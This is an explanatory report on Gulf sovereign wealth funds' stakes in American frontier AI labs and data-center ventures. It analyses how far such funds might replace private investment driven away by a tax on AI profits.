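# Gulf sovereign wealth in American AI labs and data centers, and whether it would replace investment lost to taxes on AI profits

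## The funds, the companies and the tax question

A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund. The funds of Abu Dhabi, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait draw mainly on oil and gas income, and in the past few years they have become large backers of American artificial intelligence. They, or companies close to them, hold shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX), which are frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also help pay for data centers in the United States and in their own countries. A tax on AI profits might drive private investors out of the industry. If foreign states then invested more, the tax would slow AI investment less than a forecast based only on private investors would suggest, and foreign governments would own a larger part of the industry.

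### From oil income to investment capital

A Gulf government gets much of its income from oil and gas, often through a state company such as Abu Dhabi's ADNOC. When prices are high, it earns more than it spends. Spending the surplus at once would push up local wages and prices and leave the budget exposed to the next fall in the oil price. So the government passes the surplus to a fund, which buys shares, bonds, property and whole companies, often in other countries, that continue to provide returns when oil income drops. The government can also take money back from the fund. In 2026, with the Iran war holding up oil exports, Semafor reported that Diego López, founder of Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks state investors, had warned that governments might call on the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA) and the Kuwait Investment Authority (KIA) to support their budgets.

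Global SWF's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) put the assets of the world's sovereign wealth funds above $15 trillion for the first time. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that state funds in the six Gulf monarchies managed $5.7 trillion by the consultancy's June count. That is more than a third of the total.

People who study the funds differ on their purpose, or at least on which part of it to stress. Faisal Hasan, who manages assets at Al Mal Capital in Dubai, gave The National (2026) the traditional view that a sovereign fund exists to diversify the economy and earn income for the next generation. Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, agrees that the Gulf funds turn oil revenue into investment capital, but argues that they also extend their governments' reach abroad. CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes a dual mandate of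 financial return and national goals, and says the national goals affect how a fund judges risk and how long it is willing to wait. A fund like the one Hasan describes would respond to a tax on AI profits much as a pension fund would, while the kind Roll describes might accept the lower return.

The funds differ in how much they invest at home. ADIA holds virtually nothing there, according to *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, an October 2026 analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) put about $199 billion into domestic projects over the four years to 2025, around 70 percent of what it invested, according to CFA Institute. PIF's investments in American labs therefore compete for money with Saudi ports, factories and tourist resorts, while ADIA's compete mostly with other foreign assets.

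### The institutions

Two of the nine names in the table, G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, are AI operating companies, not funds. The asset figures vary in quality. Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's most active fund, reports its own total. ADIA does not disclose its total, and The National's figure of $1.1 trillion is an estimate by Global SWF. For PIF, The National gives nearly $1 trillion, while Enterprise, a business newsletter, cites $1.2 trillion from Global SWF's annual report. The National also ranks PIF second in the Gulf behind ADIA, which would put KIA and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) below PIF.

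| Institution | Owner | Who decides | Assets | Role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi; Mubadala and G42 are the founding partners | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, chairman; Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, chief executive | $49 billion in its first fund, raised from investors worldwide | Buys stakes in labs, chip firms and data centers |
| Mubadala | Government of Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, chairman; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive | $385 billion | Partner in MGX, shareholder in G42 |
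| ADIA | Government of Abu Dhabi | Sheikh Tahnoon, chairman | About $1.1 trillion (estimate) | General investor across world markets |
| L'imad | Government of Abu Dhabi | Crown Prince Khaled bin Mohamed, chairman; Jassem Al Zaabi, chief executive | About $300 billion | Invests in infrastructure and technology, among other sectors |
| G42 | Shareholders include Mubadala, Microsoft and Silver Lake | Sheikh Tahnoon, chairman; Peng Xiao, chief executive | Not published | Develops Abu Dhabi's large data-center campus |
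| PIF | Saudi state | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, chairman | $1 trillion to $1.2 trillion (estimates) | Backs Humain |
| Humain | PIF is its main backer | Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, chairman | Not published | Saudi AI company; holds SpaceX shares through its xAI investment |
| QIA | State of Qatar | A board that the emir appoints | Not published | Early investor in xAI |
| KIA | State of Kuwait | A board under the finance minister | Not published | Co-investor in data centers |

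MGX is the hardest of these to classify. The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi's MGX envisions $10 billion in annual spending on AI* (2026) calls it an emirate-owned vehicle that expects to reach $100 billion in assets. The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) calls it a private investment firm, and reports that its first fund beat a $45 billion target with money from institutions and private investors in the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Both descriptions are fair, and the mix of state and outside money affects how MGX might respond to a tax. The emirate may accept a lower return in exchange for chips or influence, but an American institution in the same fund receives neither and presumably wants the ordinary return. Early investors may also want cash back at some point. MGX's board discussed in October how some of its holdings could provide liquidity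 to them, according to Al Bayan's *طحنون بن زايد يترأس الاجتماع الثالث لمجلس إدارة «إم جي إكس»* (2026).

G42's ownership is also unclear. Khan reported in *UAE's Mubadala takes stake in Abu Dhabi AI firm Group 42* that Mubadala gave G42 two of its technology companies, including the data-center operator Khazna, in exchange for a minority stake. Microsoft holds another minority stake. The New York Times nonetheless described G42 as controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. That may change, as TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* relays a September 2026 Bloomberg report that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

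### State, family and company in Abu Dhabi

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan is Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, and a brother of the UAE's president, who also rules Abu Dhabi. The Abu Dhabi Media Office, the government's press service, lists board meetings of ADIA, MGX and G42 that he chaired. He also chairs International Holding Company, a conglomerate, and already headed the country's largest bank when he took over ADIA, according to *Powerful UAE Royal Adds $790 Billion Fund to Sprawling Empire*, a headline item from the Center on Global Energy Policy.

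Tahnoon chairs Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, a public body, as The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed reconstitutes Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* (2025) reported. In March 2024 the council announced the creation of MGX, with Mubadala and G42 as its foundational partners, according to the UAE Embassy's *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tahnoon also heads MGX and G42, and his brother Mansour chairs Mubadala.

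Below the family, a small group of officials fills many of the remaining seats. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, is vice chairman of MGX, and sits on the boards of G42, L'imad and ADNOC, according to Mubadala Capital's *A partner of choice*. Jassem Al Zaabi chairs the emirate's finance department and runs L'imad. Al Mubarak, Al Zaabi, Peng Xiao of G42 and Martin Edelman joined Tahnoon at MGX's October 2026 board meeting, according to Al Bayan. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* lists the same four in its account of G42's year-end meeting. The only others it lists are Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban of Silver Lake, whose companies are G42's two large American shareholders.

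The Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs oversees ADIA, Mubadala, L'imad and ADNOC, and can reorganize whole funds. In January 2026 it merged ADQ, a $263 billion fund, into L'imad, according to The Circuit's *L’Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds*. The merger put ADQ, which had been under Tahnoon, under Crown Prince Khaled, the president's son, who heads L'imad. State funds also do business with the ruling family's companies. L'imad bought a $7 billion stake in a property company from two subsidiaries of Tahnoon's International Holding Company, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi assesses plans for sovereign funds in turbulent year*.

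This overlap makes it risky to treat Mubadala, MGX and G42 as three independent investors who might each step in after a tax. Mubadala's money can appear in its own accounts and again in those of the ventures it has funded, so adding the totals may count some of it twice. The overlap also makes non-financial motives more plausible than they would be in a fund with a separate board of money managers, because the official who weighs a stake in an American lab as an investment also advises the UAE president on national security.

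### Why frontier labs need outside capital

Labs spend most heavily on compute, which here means the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI models. They have to commit to much of it long before it earns anything, because someone must secure land and electricity, build the data center and buy the chips, and the lab must then train a model before it has a new product to sell. Stargate UAE, a cluster in Abu Dhabi for which OpenAI is one of the partners, grew out of a 2025 agreement between the American and Emirati governments. In June 2026, Hancock (*The Gulf states are betting big on AI*) expected the first 200 of its planned 1,000 megawatts to start up by the end of the year.

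A hypothetical example shows the size of the cash shortfall this creates. Suppose a lab spends $5 billion a year for two years on a data center, which then brings in $3.5 billion a year, after running costs, for five years. The project makes a total profit of $7.5 billion before interest, but the lab is $10 billion down at the end of the second year and does not recover that money until late in the fifth. If it starts a second, larger data center in year three, as a growing lab would, income from the first does not cover the cost, and the lab can stay short of cash for as long as it keeps growing.

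An established, profitable technology company can cover such a shortfall from its other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business of that size, so they borrow, rent compute from companies that have borrowed, or sell shares. Loans must be repaid on schedule even if the next model doesn't sell. Selling shares avoids that obligation, which suits spending with a distant and uncertain return, but it dilutes the existing owners. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which means it sold roughly 7 percent of the company if that valuation includes the new money. Hancock reports that Anthropic meant to spend the proceeds on computing capacity.

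Gulf funds are one of several sources of such money, and the others are growing. SpaceX raised about $85.7 billion when it listed its shares, according to Al Bayan, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing for possible listings. A tax might therefore drive off ordinary shareholders and pension funds as well as venture capital firms.

### What a tax does to an investor's return

Suppose private investors put $100 million into a lab for one year and get it back with a profit of $12 million. If they could have earned 10 percent elsewhere at similar risk, they would not have invested for a profit of less than $10 million. That 10 percent is their hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which they will invest. The remaining $2 million is economic rent, the profit above the minimum that makes the investment worthwhile.

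The AI company pays a company-level tax before any owner receives a return. At 25 percent, the tax takes $3 million of the $12 million profit and leaves $9 million. The owners share that $9 million in proportion to their holdings, whether an owner is a Californian pension fund or the government of Abu Dhabi. The private investor now expects a 9 percent return, which is below the hurdle rate, and invests elsewhere.

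An investor-level tax is one the owner pays on dividends or gains from selling shares. At the same 25 percent, a taxable private investor again keeps $9 million of the $12 million. A sovereign fund may keep all of it, because Section 892 of the US tax code exempts foreign governments from tax on many passive investments. The fund therefore has no tax reason to leave when the private investor does.

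A 25 percent tax on only the $2 million rent would take $500,000. Investors would keep $11.5 million, which is still above the hurdle, so none of them would need replacing. Real taxes seldom fall only on the rent, partly because tax offices can't observe an investor's hurdle rate.

A sovereign fund has no exemption from the company-level tax, so its motives can affect whether it invests. Suppose Abu Dhabi values the chip access or influence that comes with a stake, and will give up two percentage points of yearly return for them. This strategic premium lowers its hurdle rate from 10 percent to 8, so it will accept the 9 percent return that the private investor turned down. A 40 percent tax, however, would leave only $7.2 million, which is too little for Abu Dhabi as well.

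A fund needs enough free money to make a difference, as well as the willingness to invest it. The relevant measure is the offset share, the fraction of the lost private investment that sovereign money replaces. If a tax keeps out $10 billion of private money and Gulf funds add $4 billion that they would not otherwise have invested, the offset share is 40 percent. Money spent buying shares from departing investors does not directly count, because it goes to the sellers and not the lab.

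The question is therefore whether state investors with other motives would invest more when a tax lowers private investors' returns, under which taxes, and how much of the lost investment they would replace.

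## Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Gulf investors bought most of their lab shares in funding rounds, in which a private company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. A round's size is the total the company raises, and its valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. A "post-money" valuation includes the new cash. Neither the size nor the valuation shows what a particular investor paid. The labs usually name their main investors without giving amounts, so for most of these deals one can only work out limits on how much Gulf investors paid.

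The lead investor in a funding round negotiates the price and terms and usually invests one of the larger sums. "Co-lead" can mean either one of several equal leaders or an investor ranked below the leaders. When Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, it named GIC, a Singaporean state fund, and the investment firm Coatue as leaders (Anthropic, 2026). It listed MGX among five co-leads in the second rank and QIA among 30 "significant investors" in the third.

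| Date | Company | Raised | Valuation | Gulf investors | Gulf amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | MGX | Not disclosed |
| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | Not announced | QIA, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding | Not disclosed |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA (significant investor) | Not disclosed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA (significant investor) | MGX: hundreds of millions, by press reports |
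| February 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | Not announced | Humain, MGX | Humain: $3 billion |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | MGX (co-lead) | Not disclosed |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX (significant investor) | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (listing) | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion placed privately | About $1.1 trillion | MGX | Not disclosed |

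### OpenAI

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, in a $6.6 billion round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. The National (2026) reports a later investment at a $300 billion valuation, as well as purchases of secondary shares (existing shares sold by employees or earlier investors). In October 2025, MGX was among the buyers when OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation.

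MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round in 2026, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Varghese in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. The investors in the round together bought about 14 percent of OpenAI at a valuation of $852 billion.

MGX's share of that was probably small. OpenAI had announced in February that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank would supply $110 billion, which left $12 billion for everyone else, including MGX and several other large investors. The entire $12 billion would have bought only 1.4 percent of OpenAI. MGX's total holding may be bigger, because it bought its earlier shares at much lower prices. Outsiders have little information about the size of that holding until OpenAI publishes a listing prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public.

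### Anthropic's private rounds

Abu Dhabi acquired Anthropic shares before Anthropic sought money from the Gulf. In 2024 the bankruptcy estate of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, sold most of its Anthropic stake for $884 million and kept the proceeds. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, a firm associated with Mubadala, which bought 16 million shares for nearly $500 million, according to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*.

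QIA's investment in September 2025 was different because it put new money into Anthropic. The company named QIA as a significant investor in a $13 billion round, and QIA (2025) confirmed the purchase. Anthropic had earlier refused Saudi money, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital the company had previously ignored.

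Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026 is the best evidence of how much a Gulf co-lead contributes. Two days before the announcement, people familiar with the talks said that MGX would provide "hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). If that held, MGX supplied less than $1 billion, or at most about 3 percent of the round, but the terms were not final and it may have put in more. QIA also invested, and neither amount has been published.

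For its $65 billion round in May, Anthropic named four leaders and six co-leads, and listed MGX below them among the significant investors. It did not name QIA, which may have stayed out or bought too little to be listed. The total included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already committed, so at most $50 billion was new. A hypothetical $1 billion from MGX would have been 2 percent of that $50 billion.

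### Anthropic's listing and MGX's $20 billion gain

Anthropic filed the first public version of its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. It priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on Nasdaq on November 19. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering raised $93.5 billion, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy, and that $91.6 billion of this went to the company. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price in a private placement. No Gulf fund took part in that placement, but Varghese cites Bloomberg reporting that MGX added to its stake through the public offering.

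The shares closed their first day at $97.17. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at that price. The total value of the stake is that gain plus whatever MGX paid for the shares.

MGX's $20 billion gain allows a rough estimate of its stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, cites the final prospectus as showing that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were 14.6 percent of the company, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in total. MGX's gain equals the value of 206 million shares, or about 1.5 percent of the company. Because MGX paid something for its shares, it must own more than that.

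The upper limit on MGX's stake is less exact. A 5 percent stake would have been worth about $65 billion at the closing price, so a gain of only $20 billion would mean MGX had spent $45 billion. That is nearly as much as the $49 billion it raised for its first fund, which it has spread over 14 companies. A stake of around 2 percent is more plausible. It would have been worth about $26 billion and cost MGX about $6 billion.

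That is a large holding for a financial investor in Anthropic. The venture firms Lightspeed and Menlo each own less than 2 percent, according to Bloomberg figures in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). MGX is one of the company's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders such as Amazon, according to *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (界面, 2026). But Amazon and Google together hold 28 percent, many times as much as MGX.

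The source of the $20 billion is harder to work out. Lichtenberg cites a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the $83 offering price. This is above the table's $1.1 trillion, presumably because it includes shares that Anthropic may still issue to employees and noteholders. Even by that count, Anthropic's valuation rose less than fivefold between the February round and the first day's close, so a $1 billion investment in February would have gained less than $4 billion. Either MGX invested far more than the press reported, or it holds many shares that someone bought earlier at a lower price.

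MGX's stake in Anthropic may include the shares from the FTX sale. UAE Perspectives, an online publication, describes MGX's investment as building on one that Mubadala made in 2024, but it is unclear whether the shares moved to MGX. Hussain Sajwani, a private Emirati property developer, paid $50 million for some of FTX's Anthropic shares and now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. The same sixtyfold rise would make ATIC's purchase worth nearly $30 billion, if it has sold none of the shares. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, gives a lower estimate for all the buyers together, which implies a gain of no more than about $20 billion for ATIC.

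If MGX's reported gain includes those shares, most of it may come from a purchase that gave Anthropic no money. If it excludes them, Abu Dhabi's combined stake could be about twice as large as MGX's. Either way, the $20 billion does not measure how much Abu Dhabi has contributed to Anthropic's spending.

### xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk's xAI took money from a wider group of Gulf investors. Hancock reports that QIA, the Oman Investment Authority and Kingdom Holding were foundational investors in its $6 billion round in December 2024. The first two are state funds. Kingdom Holding is the investment company of the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, so its money is Gulf capital but not necessarily sovereign capital.

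Humain invested $3 billion in xAI's next large round, which raised $20 billion in early 2026. MGX also invested an undisclosed sum. Humain's 15 percent is the largest disclosed share of a frontier lab's funding round to come from a Gulf investor. Humain described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder in xAI.

Soon afterwards SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, absorbed xAI, and Humain's holding converted into SpaceX shares. The merger terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Humain's $3 billion had bought a little over 1 percent of xAI, which made up a fifth of the merged company, so Humain ended up with about a quarter of 1 percent of SpaceX. Its holding kept its value because the merged company was worth more than xAI alone, and it now included an interest in rockets and satellite internet as well as AI.

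SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq in June 2026. It initially raised $75 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, and the banks had an option that could lift the amount raised to $86.25 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). At that valuation, Humain's stake was worth roughly $4 billion, ignoring the small dilution from the new shares. Two Abu Dhabi companies, International Holding Company and Alpha Dhabi Holding, had owned SpaceX shares since 2022, as Hancock notes, so they invested before SpaceX had an AI lab.

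By June the UAE had more exposure to privately held AI labs than any other Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX alone had bought stakes in three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It therefore does not need to guess which will win, but a tax on the whole industry would reduce its returns from all three.

### What a stock-market listing changes

While Anthropic was private, its share price changed mainly when it negotiated a new funding round, often months after the last one. Now the price moves every trading day. On the afternoon after the first day's close, it was down to about $85 during a wider fall in technology stocks, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. If MGX holds 206 million shares, the minimum estimate, it lost about $2.5 billion on paper within a day. Investors' reaction to a proposed tax on AI profits would show up in the price just as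 quickly, so a government could see it before the next private round.

A listing also makes it easier for existing owners to sell. Investors in a private company often need its permission to sell, and have to find a buyer themselves. Early investors in a newly listed company usually agree to wait some months before selling their shares on the exchange. MGX could then turn its gain into cash and invest it in another lab or a data center, or return it to the fund's own investors.

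A public listing also increases the number of possible buyers. Anthropic had more than 400 venture investors before it listed, according to a PitchBook count that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Now an index fund, a foreign pension scheme or a person with a brokerage account can buy its shares. If a tax caused some shareholders to sell, a Gulf fund would compete with all of these buyers for the shares.

Purchases of existing shares bring a lab no cash, but they can help a listed lab indirectly by supporting the price at which it sells new shares. Suppose a tax would push a lab's shares down from $100 to $80. Raising $10 billion would then take 125 million new shares instead of 100 million. If Gulf funds bought enough existing shares to hold the price at $90, the lab would need to issue only about 111 million. Existing owners would give up less of the company, and the lab would be more willing to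 raise money and build. This effect is smaller and less certain than that of buying new shares directly, and it would require the funds to keep holding the shares they bought.

### Whether the rounds depended on Gulf money

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $237 billion in four private rounds in the first half of 2026. In the same six months, Gulf sovereign funds invested $53.9 billion worldwide, slightly less than half of it in the United States, according to Global SWF figures in Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026). If all of the US investment had gone to the three labs, it would have made up about 11 percent of what they raised, but much of it presumably went elsewhere. The 11 percent is only a rough upper limit, because the count may omit some investments by MGX and Humain, which are not strictly sovereign funds.

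Investors were also offering more than the labs had first expected to take. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Completes New Funding Round at $183 Billion Value* (2025) called Anthropic's $13 billion round that year a "larger-than-expected haul". The February 2026 round stood at "more than $20 billion" when the press reported MGX's talks, and it closed at $30 billion. Without MGX's hundreds of millions, it would almost certainly still have exceeded $29 billion. MGX's money was a similarly small part of Anthropic's overall finances. According to the reading of its filing in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, before the listing, and still had $131 billion on hand. Mowshowitz also puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, so the cash was not really spare, but the company was in no danger of running out that month.

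Demand was even clearer in Anthropic's public offering, where investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report that Gulf News relayed. Investors often ask for more shares than they want when they expect the banks to cut their orders, so true demand was probably lower. Even if half the orders were padding, investors wanted more than three times as many shares as Anthropic was selling.

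Of the Gulf investments in these labs, Humain's investment in xAI is the most likely to have made a difference. Humain supplied 15 percent of the round, and a lab that loses that much has to find another large investor, sell its shares at a lower price or buy fewer chips. But xAI's target was $15 billion, which it would have passed without Humain. The effect of Gulf money on xAI's 2024 round is harder to judge, because the company was younger then and the three Gulf investors' contributions are unknown. MGX's contribution to OpenAI's $122 billion round is also unknown, so its effect is uncertain, though the round depended far more on Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

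The 2026 funding rounds would probably all have succeeded without Gulf investors, though the labs might have raised slightly less or sold their shares at a slightly lower price. But all these rounds took place when private investors expected high returns with no special tax on AI profits. A tax large enough to drive many of them away would shrink the surplus of willing buyers, and a Gulf investor that made little difference in February 2026 might then matter much more.

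When a sale is oversubscribed, some investors get fewer shares than they asked for. If a tax then drives other buyers away, those investors can buy the shares even if they are no keener on AI than before. Gulf funds may be among them, but nobody has published how much MGX or QIA asked for. Many private funds may be too, so private investors might mostly fill the gap left by a mild tax.

Gulf funds would have to invest much more to replace what a harsher tax took away. Suppose the tax had removed a fifth of the $30 billion Anthropic raised in February, or $6 billion. MGX reportedly invested less than $1 billion, so it would have had to invest more than seven times as much to fill the gap by itself.

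## Financing data centers and power in the United States

When a Gulf fund buys $1 billion of new shares in a lab, the lab has $1 billion more to spend. The same sum invested in a data center can support $3 billion or $4 billion of construction, because lenders cover most of the cost. Each dollar of Gulf money may therefore finance more spending in data centers than it did in the funding rounds, as long as lenders remain willing to lend.

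### How investors and lenders share the cost

A developer normally sets up a separate company, called a project company, for each large data center. The project company owns the building, the power equipment, and sometimes the chips. Investors provide part of the money in exchange for ownership, or equity, and lenders provide the rest. A lab or cloud company signs a long lease. Its rent covers running costs first, then interest and loan repayments, and the owners get whatever is left.

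Lenders care a great deal about who the tenant is. OpenAI tried to build its own data centers but could not borrow the money, because lenders were wary of its heavy losses and unproven business model, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI therefore rents data centers instead. In Milam County, Texas, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy develops and owns the data center, while OpenAI signs the lease and controls the design. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports a much larger lease between the same two companies. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI gets capacity through Oracle, which owns the chips on a campus that the developer Crusoe built. Oracle's involvement presumably reassures lenders who would not rely on OpenAI alone.

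In a hypothetical data center that costs $10 billion, chips included, and is financed with 25 percent equity, the owners put in $2.5 billion and the lenders $7.5 billion. A sovereign fund that contributes $1 billion of the equity owns 40 percent of the project company. Forty percent of the loans is $3 billion, so the fund's $1 billion supports $4 billion of the cost. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the Abilene campus cost $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts of IT power, which is the electricity for computing equipment, excluding cooling. At that price, the fund's $1 billion would support a little over 100 megawatts.

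Suppose the rent comes to $1.6 billion a year after running costs, and interest and loan repayments take $1.2 billion. The owners divide the remaining $400 million, and the fund gets $160 million. That is 16 percent of its investment, but not all of it is profit because the chips lose value every year.

Two actual plans rely less on debt than this example. The AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), an investor group that includes MGX, wants to raise $30 billion of equity to support up to $100 billion of investment, or about $3.3 billion for each $1 billion of equity. Aligned Data Centers, an American developer that AIP and its partners have since bought, raised $5 billion of equity and over $7 billion of debt commitments in January 2025, according to CommercialSearch's *AI Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers in $40B Deal*. That is about $2.4 billion of total funding for each $1 billion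 of equity. A developer can borrow more once its buildings have tenants.

This borrowing affects how much of the investment lost to a tax a Gulf fund could replace. If the tax drove $1 billion of private equity out of the hypothetical project, $4 billion of construction would lose its funding. The fund could restore all of it by supplying the missing $1 billion, but only if the lenders kept the same terms. Lenders who feared that the tax would weaken the tenant might require 40 percent equity, and $1 billion would then support only $2.5 billion of construction.

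### What the owners can lose

The owners get paid last, so a modest fall in rent greatly reduces what they receive. If the tenant in the example paid only three quarters of its rent, or $1.2 billion, the lenders would still receive full payment and the owners would receive nothing.

If the tenant failed, the project company would have to find another one or sell the data center. If it sold for $8 billion while the company still owed $7.5 billion, the owners would share $500 million, and the sovereign fund would get back $200 million of its $1 billion. A 20 percent fall in value would have cost the fund 80 percent of its money. If the sale price were below $7.5 billion, the fund would lose everything, and the lenders would lose money too. Lenders to a project company usually can't pursue the owners' other assets, so the fund's loss would stop at $1 billion unless it had guaranteed the loans.

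Chips can also lose their value sooner than the owners planned. Suppose the owners spent $6 billion of the $10 billion on chips they expected to rent out for six years. If newer chips made them worthless after four, the owners would still have $2 billion of the cost to recover, equal to 80 percent of their equity. A tenant with a six-year lease would still owe the rent, and so would bear that loss. The owners would bear it if the lease were shorter, if the tenant failed, or if they had to lower the rent to keep the tenant.

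A data center's owners often do not own the chips. In *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Epoch AI expects Oracle to own the hardware at five of OpenAI's seven American Stargate sites and SoftBank at the other two. A fund with a stake in the developer of one of these sites is therefore less exposed to aging chips. It could still lose money if the tenant left, or if the building could not power and cool the next generation of chips.

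MGX has a further problem because it owns shares both in OpenAI and in companies that build data centers for it. If OpenAI ran short of money, its shares would fall at the same time as those companies became less certain of collecting rent from it. A tax on OpenAI's profits would also affect both investments.

### Money and capacity in the main ventures

Press coverage of these projects often doesn't distinguish between money that investors have announced, committed and spent. An announcement is a plan. A commitment is a promise to pay, usually with conditions, and an investor may take years to pay it in full. Capacity figures can be similarly unclear, because developers often include data centers they hope to build as well as those already running.

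| Venture | Gulf investor | Money | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Stargate | MGX | $500 billion announced in total, about $7 billion of it from MGX; no confirmed MGX spending | Over 9 GW planned; about 1.2 GW running, all at Abilene |
| Vantage's two Stargate sites | MGX, through a minority stake in Vantage | MGX has completed its purchase; price not announced | 3.3 GW planned; none running in April 2026 |
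| AI Infrastructure Partnership | MGX, KIA | $30 billion of equity sought; Aligned is its first investment | Aligned's |
| Aligned Data Centers | MGX, KIA | Purchase completed at a value of about $40 billion; $5 billion more committed | 6.4 GW running and planned combined |
| Energy Capital Partners venture | L'imad (formerly ADQ) | Over $25 billion announced | 25 GW of power plants planned |

### US Stargate

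President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025 as a $500 billion program of data centers for OpenAI. Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX as the initial equity funders. They planned to invest $100 billion at first and another $400 billion over four years. The first $100 billion was to combine equity with money SoftBank borrowed from outside lenders, according to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025).

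MGX's share was about $7 billion. A magazine profile on Magzter, citing The Information, described this as a plan, while UAE Preferred's *MGX Invests in American AI* (2025) said MGX "has committed" the money. If equity covered 25 percent of the cost, as in the earlier example, $7 billion would support $28 billion of construction, almost enough to build another site like Abilene.

MGX has probably not paid much of the $7 billion announced for Stargate, so the sum is best counted as announced rather than paid. According to The Decoder, The Information reported in February 2026 that the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centers, and that its three main partners had spent months arguing over who was responsible for what. MGX's board discussed the firm's OpenAI shares in May and October, but neither Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026*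 (2026) nor Al Bayan mentions an investment in US Stargate in its account of those meetings.

OpenAI's partners went ahead with the data centers anyway, under separate deals that kept the Stargate name. Oracle agreed to supply 4.5 gigawatts across several sites, and it shares the cost of delays and overruns with OpenAI. Abilene is the most advanced site. Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings there, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two began operating around the start of November, which would bring the campus to 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 gigawatts including cooling and other equipment.

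Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* does not list MGX among the partners for Abilene. Abu Dhabi is linked to the site through Mubadala, whose asset-management arm co-led a $1.38 billion funding round that Crusoe, the site's developer, announced in October 2025. That money went to the company as a whole, so it is unclear how much, if any, paid for Abilene.

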